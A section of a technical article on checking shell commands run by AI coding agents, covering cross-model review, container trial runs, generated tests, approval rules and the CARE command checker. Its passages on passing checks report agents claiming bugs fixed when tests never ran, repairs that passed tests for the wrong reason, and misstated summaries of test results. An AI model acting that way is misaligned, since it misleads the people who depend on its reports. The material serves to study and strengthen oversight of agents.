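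The measured benefit is small so far. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten talks, all in Korean, and then plant five errors in each. Reviewers looked for these 150 errors across 900 sessions under ten conditions. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of planted errors a reviewer found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error. Opus scored 27.1% in the original conversation and 28.6% in a fresh one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

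Opus scored 21.7% when asked to look again in the same conversation, significantly lower than in a fresh review. Part of the drop may come from the request, because it told the model to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before and only its second list was scored. But the two lists together contained only 53 of the 150 errors in the first run, whereas two fresh reviews found 64.

### Two reviews by one model or by two

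Song also used three outside reviewers: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how many planted errors one or two reviews found in the first run. All these reviewers saw only the text or code, not the original request.

| Reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| One by Opus, in a fresh conversation | 56 of 150 (37.3%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
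| Two by Opus, in separate fresh conversations | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more of the errors than the two Opus reviews, a statistically significant difference. Mixed pairs also did better across the three runs, finding between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, while Opus pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

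The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from using two different models, since a single review by GPT-5.4 found as many errors as two by Opus. On the 29 items that allowed both comparisons, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which is not a significant difference. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the mixed pair's share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

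The light model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave no advantage. Its F1 was 24.0% with the request and 27.0% without it, both below the 28.6% for a fresh review by Opus. In 136 of their 1,995 unmatched findings, outside reviewers appeared to flag a feature or tool as non-existent, often perhaps because they did not recognise it. For a shell script, looking up the command on the machine exposes this kind of false alarm.

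These figures are limited evidence about scripts. Only ten of the 30 items were code, and on those the fresh Opus review had a higher F1 (40.7%) than GPT-5.4 with the request (37.2%) or without it (29.8%). Song gives no margin of error for these scores. A reviewer that hasn't seen the request would also be unlikely to notice a fault like `-mtime 30`.

The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4. A program matched findings to planted errors partly by Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the first run were in English. Song did not check the matches by hand.

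The records for Opus are also incomplete. Song excluded one run of same-conversation reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the program that had written the result files, so they might not have come from the model. Song kept the other Opus reviews, which also lack raw output, but describes them as unverified. Fourteen failed sessions by outside reviewers are missing from the analysis.

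### Weaker and stronger reviewers

The clearest evidence on strength comes from programming-contest problems. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each write programs for 116 LiveCodeBench problems. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other's, without running them. The reviewer had to return either the original program or a corrected version. The table shows how many of the returned programs passed the tests.

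| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Opus repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's failing programs and broke 5 working ones. GPT-5.5 repaired 3 of Opus's programs and broke 13, in one case by replacing a working method for finding medians with one that failed. Opus was therefore a significantly better reviewer of its own programs than GPT-5.5, a weaker model.

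GPT-5.5 also improved its own programs by reviewing them, repairing 21 and breaking 6, while Opus gained nothing from reviewing its own. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Opus had already checked more while writing, since it took 86 seconds per problem and GPT-5.5 took 39. At least one repair had nothing to do with reasoning, because Opus just removed formatting marks that had stopped the test software from reading the program.

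The experiment covers only two models, which differ in both strength and origin, so it cannot separate the effects of strength and origin. The reviewers also rewrote programs. A weaker reviewer that could only accept or reject them would not have broken those 13 programs, although it might have rejected them.

A broader comparison does favour using a different model as the reviewer, but it tested other kinds of task. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models on mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. They calculated how much the share of correct answers would rise if a system kept drawing answers until the reviewing model accepted one. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger when they checked answers from another model in the same family, and largest when the answers came from a different family.

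Some of this pattern may arise because a strong model's own answers leave little room for improvement, while other families include weak models whose answers leave plenty. The false acceptance rates are harder to explain this way. Models that were better at solving the problems wrongly accepted more of their own answers and those of models in the same family, but slightly fewer from other families. Even so, a strong model's remaining mistakes may be hard for any reviewer to catch.

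Lu and colleagues also searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check", which appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers but only 1% to 2% of the older Llama 3 models' answers. A model that already checks its work while solving a problem probably gains less from reviewing it again.

### A preference for code by models

A different reviewer could still be too lenient if models tend to trust code written by other models. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge Java and Python functions written by people and by the same eight models. Averaged over all judges, the share of Java functions judged correct was higher than the share that passed the tests by between 0.32 and 0.42 for each model's code, but 0.37 lower for human code.

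These numbers make the preference look larger than it is. All the human functions in the comparison passed their tests, so a judge could only underrate them, but the models' functions often failed, so a judge could often overrate them. A fairer comparison uses only correct functions. GPT-4-turbo, the best judge, rejected 47% of the human Java functions but only 28% of all correct Java functions, including the human ones. So some preference for model-written code seems to remain, although the functions that models got right were probably easier to judge.

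Among the judges, only GPT-4-turbo favoured its own code over that of other models to a statistically significant degree, and the effect was negligible. So changing the reviewer would not have removed the leniency. All eight models are now old, and GPT-4-turbo accepted half of the incorrect Java functions, so the exact rates do not apply to current reviewers. The result still supports testing a reviewer on scripts by the model whose scripts it will check, since a test on human scripts could overstate the reviewer's false rejection rate and understate its false acceptance rate.

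### One model in several roles

A developer with only one model can give it several roles, for example by asking it to review a script first as a security expert and then as a performance expert. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (Rajan, 2025) reports results for a system with four specialists, covering correctness, security, performance and style. On 29 code samples, average accuracy rose from 32.8% with one specialist to 72.4% with all four.

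But the 32.8% is an average over specialists of very different quality. The correctness specialist reached 75.9% alone, and adding the other three lowered the number of correct verdicts from 22 to 21. The correctness and performance specialists reached 79.3% as a pair, also better than all four together. On a larger set of 99 samples, the full system rejected half of the correct code, and its accuracy of 68.7% was below the 71.7% it would have got by rejecting everything. The specialists were also fixed programs that searched for patterns in the code, so their results don't show what a language model gains from playing several roles.

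A role may still change what a model notices in a review. In a small security audit of two C libraries, Song had each of three models review the code as an attacker, a defender and a system architect. Reviews by one model in two different roles shared on average 23% of their combined findings, compared with 15% for reviews by two models in the same role. However, nobody checked whether the findings were real, and false alarms can also make two lists differ.

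### Choosing one or two reviewers

If there is money for only one review, the reviewer should be the strongest model available, even if that model also wrote the script. It should work in a fresh conversation that contains the request and the script, and return a verdict instead of a new version. If another model wrote the script, it may be better to have the strongest model write it instead and skip the review. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, Opus alone solved 106 problems at $0.23 each, while GPT-5.5 with a review by Opus solved 104 at $0.44 each. A review is still worth paying for when a script can destroy data, because a rejection can stop a mistake even when the reviewer cannot repair it.

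If a script gets two reviews, a sensible default is to use two strong models from different companies, keep each from seeing the other's verdict, and run the script only if both accept it. If the only other model is much weaker, a second fresh review by the strong one is probably better, perhaps with a separate question about empty variables and unusual file names. Adding models does not always help. In Mahmud's hardware test, a vote of three models only matched the best single model.

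To choose between possible pairs of reviewers, a team can give both reviewers in each pair the same set of incorrect scripts and count those that both accept. If each reviewer accepts 10 of 100 incorrect scripts and their errors are independent, they should have about one error in common. Five or more in common would occur by chance in well under 1% of such tests, and would mean that the second reviewer catches at most half of what the first one misses. The team also needs to test the pair on correct scripts, because requiring two approvals can increase false rejections but not reduce them.

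## Reviewers that read the surrounding code, write tests or make a trial run

A reviewer that sees only the request and the script has to guess the rest, such as what `LOG_DIR` contains or what another program will do when the script calls it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, a common command for removing the files that a build produced. The project's Makefile determines what the command deletes. In one project that is the `build` folder, and in another it is the source code and its history. The command looks the same in both, so a reviewer has to read the Makefile or run the command on a copy of the project.

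### A trial run of the log script

A trial run needs files for which the correct outcome is known in advance. The following script, `trial.sh`, creates them, lists every file with a checksum of its contents, runs the script under test (`clean.sh`) and shows what changed.

```
mkdir -p /t/logs /t/other /t/work
cd /t/work || exit 1
mk() { echo data > "$2"; touch -d "$1 hours ago" "$2"; }
mk 240  /t/logs/new.log
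mk 732  /t/logs/edge.log
mk 1080 /t/logs/old.log
mk 1080 '/t/logs/app copy.log'
mk 1080 /t/logs/old.txt
mk 1080 /t/other/old.log
mk 0    /t/work/copy.log
list() { find / -xdev -type f -exec sha256sum {} + | sort; }
list > /dev/shm/before
LOG_DIR="$1" bash /in/clean.sh; echo "exit status: $?"
list > /dev/shm/after
diff /dev/shm/before /dev/shm/after
```

The test files are 10, 30.5 and 45 days old, with the ages written in hours so that a change to summer time cannot shift them. Each file has some content so that the test can detect a script that empties files instead of deleting them. The file `copy.log` is in the directory the script runs from, where the `xargs` version can delete it by mistake.

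This must never run on a real machine, since one of the faulty versions searches the whole file system. Docker, a program that runs software in isolated containers, can supply a disposable Debian system without network access:

```
docker run --rm --network none -v "$PWD:/in:ro" debian bash /in/trial.sh /t/logs
docker run --rm --network none -v "$PWD:/in:ro" debian bash /in/trial.sh ''
```

The current directory should contain only the two scripts, and the container can read it but not change it. The second command repeats the trial in a fresh container with `LOG_DIR` empty. According to the request, the first run should delete `old.log` and `app copy.log` from the log directory and nothing else, and the second should delete nothing.

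| Version | Deleted with the variable set | Result with the variable empty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | `old.log`, `app copy.log` | stops with an error |
| Missing quotation mark | nothing, syntax error | nothing, syntax error |
| `-mtime 30` | `edge.log` | stops with an error |
| `xargs` | `old.log`, `/t/work/copy.log` | error message, but exit status zero |
| `"$LOG_DIR/"` | `old.log`, `app copy.log` | deletes old logs everywhere in the container |

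The two runs expose all four faults, including the two that neither the parser nor ShellCheck reports. The last version passes the first run, so a test without the empty variable would have missed its fault. In the second run of the `xargs` version, the `:?` guard stops `find`, but `xargs` still runs `rm -f` with no file names. That command succeeds, and the script exits with status zero.

The trial tests only the cases someone thought of. If the real log directory is a symbolic link, the correct version passes both runs but then deletes nothing from the real directory. A third run with a link at `/t/logs` would reveal this.

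### Running on a copy of the real files

Testing a script on the real files avoids having to imagine every case. An overlay file system makes this possible without copying them all, because it lets the script read the real files but stores the script's changes in a separate layer. *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) describes an existing Linux command, `try`, that works this way. `try` runs a command, lists the files the command would have changed and offers to apply the changes. The paper's own tool, ShellVis, shows the effects of each line of a script as the user edits it. Both tools protect only files, so a script running in ShellVis can still contact a server or stop another program.

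The layer has to capture every file change. Git, for instance, can restore only the files it tracks when a trial is undone, but *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) points out that agents also install packages and change hidden configuration files.

Wu and colleagues built a trial run into the agent's software. Their system, Caper, works in four steps:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
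2. It runs the command there and records the files it touches, the programs it starts and the connections it attempts.
3. It condenses this record, often tens of kilobytes, into a report of at most 8 kilobytes, which a reviewing model reads together with the user's request.
4. If the reviewer accepts, the container keeps the new state. If not, the software restores the snapshot and tells the agent the reason.

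An accepted command runs only once, so nothing can change between the trial and the real run. This works only if the files that matter are inside the container.

In 102 tasks, a harmless-looking command called a tool that deleted or overwrote a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of these tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper also blocked only 1.0% of 102 matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. When the reviewer received predicted effects instead of observed ones, harm fell but false blocking did not. On a broader set of 682 tasks, Caper's harm rate was 6.7%, against at least 14.8% for the other systems. Only 174 of those tasks concern an agent's own mistakes on a reasonable request, and each system attempted each task once, so the rates for such mistakes could differ.

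Observed effects probably help reviewers most when they can't tell from the command's text what will happen. For short functions, where reviewers can see all the code, Farrag found only a small gain from showing them the results of examples. The report of effects also has to contain the right facts. For the log script with `-mtime 30`, a list of deleted names would show `edge.log`, but the reviewer would need the file's age to recognise the mistake.

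### Reviewers that read but do not run

When nobody can rebuild the environment for a trial run, a reviewer can still read the files around the script. For the log script, it could look for the line that sets `LOG_DIR`, check whether the directory is a link and find out which user the script runs as.

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, tested how well this works for changes to large programs. A model received two patches for the same bug and had to predict whether they would give the same results in the project's tests. It could search and read the project, including the tests, but could not run them. In the structured version of the task, the model had to fill in a template:

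- what each patch changes;
- for each test, whether it will pass with each patch, with a trace of the code that leads there;
- a counterexample if the results differ;
- a conclusion that follows from these entries.

In one example, two patches to Django, a framework for websites, print a year as two digits, and one of them calls `format()`. In an unstructured review, the model assumed this was Python's built-in function and judged the patches equivalent. When the template required it to look up the definition, the model found that the file defines another `format()`, which expects a date and fails when given a number.

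On 170 deliberately difficult pairs of patches, the template raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.2% to 88.8%, but the model took about 2.8 times as many steps. The published percentages imply that false alarms, where the model saw a difference between equivalent patches, fell from 22 to 7, while missed differences fell only from 15 to 12. Missed differences are more dangerous because they correspond to accepting a wrong script.

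In a second test, the model compared 200 agent-written patches with the correct solution. It was right for 86.0% when it saw only the problem and the patches, 87.5% when it also saw the full text of the changed files, 87.0% when it could explore the project freely and 93.0% when it explored with the template. Access to more files did not help Opus until the template also made it account for what it read, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained a little from free exploration. The remaining errors occurred mainly because the model assumed what a function does without tracing it, guessed the behaviour of an outside library from its name, or noticed a difference and dismissed it as irrelevant.

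Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, trained a small model for a similar job. The model first writes two to four questions about the bug and its known solution, such as where the fix should take effect and what else it could break. For each question, a separate agent searches the project with read-only commands and returns a short answer with evidence. The model then scores the patch between 0 and 1.

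The trained model scored a correct patch higher than an incorrect one in 81.0% of comparisons on SWE-bench Verified, where guessing would give 50%, and in 72.1% on a second collection that covers more programming languages. GPT-5.4, judging without exploring the project, reached 75.9% and 59.5%. With no questions, the trained model still reached 78.3% on SWE-bench Verified, so the questions account for about half of its lead over GPT-5.4 there.

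Zeng and colleagues also used the scores instead of real test results to train a coding agent. The table shows the percentage of issues the agent resolved on three benchmarks.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this stage | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| With Dockerless scores | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| With test results | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

The two methods finished within 1.3 points of each other. But this stage of training changed the results by only a few points, and a score that is often wrong about single patches can still help training. The near tie is therefore no reason to replace a trial run with such a score when checking one particular script.

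Both of these methods also had a known correct solution for comparison, which a user with a new script does not. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, tested a method that doesn't need one. An agent read the project and wrote a checklist for the fix, and another model scored 16 candidate patches against it. For one of the two models that wrote patches, the top-scoring patch was correct for 54.2% of the issues, compared with 39.6% for a random choice and 49.0% for a choice by generated tests. Reading the project helped modestly. When the agent wrote the checklist without reading it, the success rate fell by 1.4 percentage points for this model and by 4.0 for the other.

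Being able to run code also helps the model that writes it. Zeng and colleagues had four strong models fix bugs with and without a working copy of each project's environment. Without it, the models' resolution rates were 3.0 to 13.9 percentage points lower, 7.1 on average.

### Tests that models write

Having a model write `trial.sh` as well saves time, since the test takes longer to write than the log script, but the test may repeat the script's mistake. Suppose a model treats `-mtime 30` as "more than 30 days". Its test might check only that the script deletes a log that is 30 days and one minute old. The faulty script would pass this test and the correct one would fail.

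Tests that agents write for their own patches let through many errors. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), 50 of the 229 first-draft patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that had passed generated tests failed the benchmark's own tests, as did 58 of 176 by GPT-4o. Once an agent has used a test to revise its patch, passing that test is even weaker evidence that the patch is correct, because the agent keeps changing the patch until it passes.

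Existing tests are a somewhat better check than scripts the agent writes itself. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), a study of 893 runs by Qwen3.6-27B, 40% of the patches that had passed only a script the agent wrote failed the hidden tests. When the agent had run the file or module that contained the hidden tests, 28% still failed.

One easy remedy is to run the test on code that should fail. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, ran each generated test with the patch and again without it. A test that passed both times received no credit. Initially, the model's median test contained no assertions, so it could reject code only by crashing. The researchers then trained the model by rewarding tests that caught deliberately broken versions of a patch. The tests' false acceptance rate fell from 30.0% to 12.6%, and their false rejection rate fell from 32%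 to 20%.

The trained model's tests caught 91% of planted faults of the kinds used in training but only 74% of faulty repairs written by other models. Mahmud's reviewers also caught planted faults more easily. For the log script, a test should at least reject a script that does nothing and the versions with `-mtime 30` and plain `xargs`. The test must reject them through a failed assertion. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) warns that a test can fail on the old code merely because it imports a function that only the patch adds.

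A generated test can also be too strict, and the largest measurement so far suggests that this is the more common fault. For *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write verifiers for 222 tasks, such as cancelling a booking, changing a customer's order or fixing a bug. A verifier is a program that returns pass or fail for any attempt at its task. The researchers then ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden attempts, including unusual but valid solutions, ordinary errors and attempts to cheat the check.

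The verifiers accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of the valid solutions, depending on the model, and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of the invalid ones. A verifier that crashed or gave no verdict counted as wrong whether the solution was valid or not. Acceptance of valid solutions was lowest, averaging 27.7% across the models, where the verifier had to judge an interaction or the state it left behind. A test of a shell script has to do the same.

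GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score. Its verifiers failed to accept 32.6% of the valid solutions and accepted at most 5.4% of the invalid ones. If 100 of 1,000 scripts were wrong, a verifier with these rates would accept about 607 correct scripts and at most 5 wrong ones, and roughly three in four of the scripts it refused would be correct. That might be tolerable for scripts that delete files, but it would block too many correct scripts for an agent to use it in everyday work.

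In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution. In one banking task, the verifier's list of permitted operations omitted a harmless query, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. In a shop task, a verifier counted office items by keyword, missed the headphones and also rejected all nine valid solutions.

The models had tested their verifiers but did not notice the mistaken rule. Some had tried only solutions that fitted it, and others submitted the verifier although no correct solution had passed. More reasoning effort barely changed GPT-6 Astra's scores, but the model used up the limit of 20 test runs on far more tasks, often before it had written the verifier.

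One solution known to be correct is enough to catch a verifier that rejects everything. A verifier for the log script should also accept a second correct script that works differently, such as one that uses `-print0` with `xargs -0`. If it rejects that script, it may be checking for the word `-delete` instead of checking the files.

### Passing checks and finished tasks

Even a sound test can pass for the wrong reason. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) traces how this happened in repairs by two small open models.

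One task concerned an object in Django that passes text on to an output stream. Streams often collect text before sending it, and the command `flush` makes them send it at once. Calling `flush` on the Django object had no effect on the underlying stream, and the model was supposed to fix that. The official test wrote some text, called `flush`, wrote more text and then checked whether the underlying stream had been flushed at any point.

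Qwen3-Coder-30B changed the writing function so that every write flushed the stream, but it did not fix `flush` itself. The test passed because the writes had triggered the event it checked for. When Gao cleared the record after the first write and then called `flush`, the repair failed. The repair also caused a new error on streams that can write but have no `flush`.

A test of the log script can go wrong in the same way. If it checks only that `old.log` is absent at the end, it will pass even if a typo prevented `old.log` from ever being created, so `trial.sh` lists the files before and after the run.

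Other checks never reached the code they were meant to test. In one case, the model's edit broke a function that the test program needed to start. Neither of the two requested tests ran, yet the model reported the bug as fixed. Gao also examined a helper script that could report all tests as clean when the test runner was not installed. Software should therefore count the tests that ran and treat zero as a failure. Published benchmarks have similar defects. Yin and colleagues had to discard 35 tasks because the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed.

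In five other cases, an agent had tested its change against a simulation, such as a stand-in for a database. Gao ran the same test scripts on the unrepaired code, and they passed there too. Such stand-ins, called mocks, are a normal part of testing, but *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), a study of more than 1.2 million commits, found that coding agents were more likely than other contributors to add them to tests.

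The final report can be wrong even if the verdict is right. Gao gave two models records of test runs and asked what they showed. All 122 verdicts they gave were correct, but 16 of the answers misstated facts and another 11 made claims that went beyond what the tests had covered. An agent's software should therefore store the command, exit status and list of changed files itself instead of relying on the agent's summary. Gao selected these cases to explain how such failures arise, so the counts don't measure how often they occur.

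### Reviewing only some of an agent's steps

An agent may issue 40 or 50 commands for one task, and most of them only read files or run tests. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, tested whether it is worth reviewing them all. Their small model scores each command before it runs. The command goes ahead if the score is high. Otherwise, the agent proposes alternatives and the small model picks the best.

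The table shows the results on SWE-bench Verified for two agents. Cost is relative to the same agent without review.

| Review | MiniMax-M2.7, resolved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, resolved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.47% | 1.00 | 72.60% | 1.00 |
| Low-scoring steps only | 77.20% | 1.09 | 74.27% | 1.13 |
| Every step, by an untrained small model | 76.40% | 2.26 | 72.53% | 2.03 |
| Every step, by the agent's own model | 75.27% | 3.35 | 72.67% | 3.99 |

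The selective method compared alternatives at fewer than 4% of the steps and did at least as well as comparing them at every step. But its gain of about 1.7 points is small, and results varied by about a point between runs. The cost figures also leave out the small model, which has to score every command.

Zou and colleagues trained the model to score whether a command brings the agent closer to solving the task, not whether it could cause damage, so a command that deletes too much may still score well. Their results support reviewing only some commands to save money, but any command that can destroy data needs a check whatever its score.

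### What a trial run cannot reproduce

A script that passes its trial run can still fail on the real system, because the copy differs from it in several ways.

Other programs keep changing the real files. A log may have gained new entries since the copy was made, or a program may still hold an old log open. On Linux, deleting an open file removes its name but does not free its disk space until the program closes it. A trial with seven small files would not reveal that the clean-up had freed no space.

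The trial should use the same kind of account as the real run, because permissions affect what the script can delete. In the Docker trial, the script runs as the administrator and can delete anything in the container. On the real machine, it may run as a user who cannot delete files from the log directory, in which case `find` reports errors and leaves the files there. The reverse is more dangerous, because a trial as an ordinary user can hide damage that the script would do when an administrator runs it.

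A script that downloads a package or queries a database fails in a trial run without network access, even if the script is correct. A stand-in for the network service lets the script continue, but it only returns the answers that the stand-in's author expected. Wu and colleagues suggest allowing connections to sources such as package registries, because the downloads are saved in the container and disappear when the software restores the snapshot. Their software also records attempts to reach blocked addresses.

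Some faults appear only when two events happen in a particular order. Gao examined a component of the Neon database system that deletes files in the background. Gao paused it at a particular moment and showed that its shutdown could report no work left just before another deletion began. An ordinary trial run would rarely hit that moment. The first run can also differ from later ones. In a decompression library, a call that should have requested no memory requested four bytes the first time and none once the library had warmed up, so a test that began with a warm-up missed the fault.

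Restoring a snapshot cannot undo some actions, such as sending an email, making a payment or deleting a file on someone else's server. If a trial run can reach the real service, the script may take these actions for real. The provider may offer a test account, and some commands have a dry-run option. Without either, the trial has to be kept away from the service and can only show what the script would have sent.

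The isolation can also fail, as it did when Sebastien Guillemot lost 700 GB of files in a test of deletion safeguards. Before running a script that deletes files, it is worth placing a marker file outside the container and confirming that a command inside cannot see or remove it.

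## Deciding whether an agent may run the script

An agent may issue a hundred commands for one task, usually with nobody watching. Running every available check on each command would take longer than the task. The agent's software therefore needs rules for which commands may run immediately, which need a check first and which need a person's approval.

### Errors over many commands

If each of 100 commands has a 99% chance of being correct, all 100 are correct only 37% of the time. If checks stop nine in ten faulty commands and the agent replaces each stopped command with a correct one, the failure rate per command falls to 0.1% and the chance that all 100 are correct rises to 90%.

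This calculation assumes that errors are independent, that every replacement is correct and that a single faulty command ruins the task. Independence is doubtful, because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same hard tasks. If half the tasks had no faulty commands and 2% of the commands in the other half were faulty, the average would still be 1%, but 57% of the tasks would finish without an error. Some problems also affect every command at once, such as an unescaped layer in the command path or a temperature at which the agent writes nonsense.

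The third assumption is too pessimistic when the error is visible. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 a shell and 174 tasks in a simulated software company. About 7.9% of the shell calls failed, and after 76.3% of those failures the next call began with the same command. This suggests that the models usually tried again, though not necessarily that they succeeded.

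An agent can't respond to a silent failure because it sees no error. In QuoteBench, 35% of the failures on the direct path were silent. If 1% of an agent's commands failed, and it recovered from all the visible failures but none of the silent ones, a run of 100 commands would succeed 70% of the time. A parser would hardly raise that figure, since it mostly stops visible failures. A check that caught 90% of the silent failures would raise it to 97%.

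Noticing a mistaken deletion does not restore the files, but only some commands can do lasting damage. If seven of the 100 commands in a task can do so, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one accident is 6.8% per task. Stopping nine in ten of the faulty commands before they run lowers it to 0.7%. A team that runs 1,000 such tasks a year would still expect about seven accidents.

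### What a wrong run and a needless refusal cost

Let *p* be the probability that the script in hand is wrong, given what the checks have found. Let *L* be the cost of running a wrong script and *C* the cost of refusing a correct one. Running the script has an expected cost of *p* · *L*, and refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) · *C*. Running it is the cheaper choice if

$$p < \frac{C}{C+L}$$

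The table assumes that a needless refusal costs two minutes, while the agent looks for another way or a person reads the script.

| Cost of a wrong run | Highest acceptable probability that the script is wrong |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes to restore a snapshot | 29% |
| 8 hours of lost work | 0.4% |
| 40 hours of lost work | 0.08% |

An agent whose scripts are wrong 1% of the time can run the first kind of script without a check, but it needs one when a day's work is at risk. If the reviewer accepts 10% of wrong scripts and rejects 4% of correct ones, about 0.1% of the accepted scripts are wrong, which is low enough when a day's work is at risk but not when a week's work is. Adding a second reviewer that misses half of the wrong scripts the first one missed lowers the share to about 0.05%, which is just low enough for a week's work.

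Showing that fewer than 0.08% of accepted scripts are wrong requires checking more than 3,500 of them without finding a failure, so it is usually easier to reduce *L*. If the software takes a snapshot before the script runs, a mistake may waste five minutes instead of 40 hours, and the acceptable probability of a mistake rises from 0.08% to 29%. This works only if someone notices the mistake while the snapshot still exists.

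*L* is an average over mistakes of very different sizes. If 95 in 100 wrong runs each lose five minutes and the other five each lose a week's work, the average loss is about 125 minutes, and the five large losses account for 120 of those minutes. An estimate based on typical mistakes would therefore be far too low.

The time lost to a refusal varies too. If an agent stops at midnight and nobody answers until eight in the morning, *C* is eight hours, and a 17% risk of losing a week's work would be acceptable under the formula. It is better to let the agent carry on with other parts of the task while it waits for a reply, which reduces *C*.

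The same time losses determine whether a check is worth using. If 1% of scripts fail and each failure loses eight hours, a check with the error rates above saves an average of 4.3 minutes per script and wastes about five seconds on false alarms. If each failure loses only five minutes, the check saves less than three seconds per script and still wastes five. For commands that are easy to undo, such a check wastes more time than it saves, even if it is free and instant.

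### A procedure for one command

The acceptable risk depends heavily on *L*, so the software should first check what the command can change and whether anyone can undo it.

| What the command can change | Example | What it needs before it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | listing or searching files | nothing |
| Only things the software can restore | a command in a container with a snapshot | static checks |
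| Files without a backup | the log script | static checks, a reviewer and a dry run or trial run |
| Other people's data, or anything outside the machine | deleting a shared branch, sending an email | all of these, and a person's approval |

The full procedure has six steps, and most commands need only some of them:

1. Classify the command with fixed rules.
2. Run the static checks and block anything that does not parse.
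3. Send the command to a reviewer if the rules cannot settle the case or a mistake would be expensive.
4. Make a trial run, or a dry run if the tool offers one.
5. Ask a person if the command could still do damage that nobody can undo, or if the request leaves the target open.
6. Run the command and compare the final state with the request.

The first word of a command is not enough to classify it. `find` normally only reads, but it deletes files when given `-delete`, and `python` can run arbitrary code. If the rules do not recognise a command, the software should treat it as potentially damaging.

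The log script deletes files, so unless there is a backup, it goes through at least the first four steps. The parser and ShellCheck find nothing wrong with the `-mtime 30` version, but a good reviewer will probably reject it. If the reviewer accepts it, the dry run lists files from a single day. A fixed program can then turn that list into a question for a person, such as "Delete 12 files under `/srv/app/logs`, all between 30 and 31 days old?", which is much easier to judge than the command. For the version with the empty variable, the question would show `/` as the directory.

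### Fixed rules first

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for single shell commands that applies fixed rules and uses a language model only for unclear cases. The checker first rewrites a command in a standard form, then calculates four scores between 0 and 1 for the kind of action, the paths involved, any match with 139 known dangerous patterns, and suspicious structure. The first three scores each count for 30% of the total, and the last counts for 10%.

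CARE allows commands with a total score below 0.15 and blocks those with 0.35 or more. It blocks a command that scores between these limits if it finds one strong piece of evidence, such as a write to a protected path, and otherwise sends the command to the model. The path score distinguishes reading from writing, so `cat /etc/os-release`, which displays a system file, scores low, while a command that adds a line to `/etc/profile` scores high.

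Liu and colleagues tested CARE on 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands. It passed only 23 of the 549 to the model. CARE blocked 75.91% of the dangerous commands and 0.91% of the safe ones, for an F1 of 85.64%, and took an average of 2.32 milliseconds per command. When the same model judged every command, it blocked 67.27% of the dangerous commands and 11.25% of the safe ones, and took about 46 milliseconds.

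The model contributed little to CARE's result. The fixed rules alone caught the same share of dangerous commands but blocked six safe ones, compared with three when the model was included. The three extra commands that the model allowed all used `rsync` to copy files between machines, and a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The scores for the kind of action and the paths mattered most to the F1 of the fixed rules. Removing the path score lowered it from 84.99% to 68.04%, and removing the action score instead lowered it to 58.31%.

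When Liu and colleagues lowered the first threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 in the version of CARE without a model, that version caught 96.82% of dangerous commands instead of 75.91%, but blocked 23.10% of safe ones instead of 1.82%. If 1% of 10,000 commands are dangerous, the lower threshold catches about 21 more of them and blocks about 2,100 more safe ones. It is therefore worthwhile only if a missed command does more harm than about 100 needless refusals, which would take up a little over three hours at two minutes each.

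With the original thresholds and the model, CARE would stop about 76 of those 100 dangerous commands. It would also block about 90 safe ones, so more than half of its refusals would be false alarms. The dangerous commands in the test came mostly from collections of attacks, so CARE could catch a quite different share of an agent's ordinary mistakes.

CARE only checks whether a command is harmful, so it can let through a harmless command that is wrong. It is not given the user's request, so it cannot determine whether `-mtime 30` or `-mtime +30` is right. On 300 harmless tasks, it blocked only one command, but the commands solved 57% of the tasks, almost the same share as without CARE. It also checks each command separately, so it cannot detect that an earlier command set `LOG_DIR` to the wrong path.

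### How coding agents approve commands

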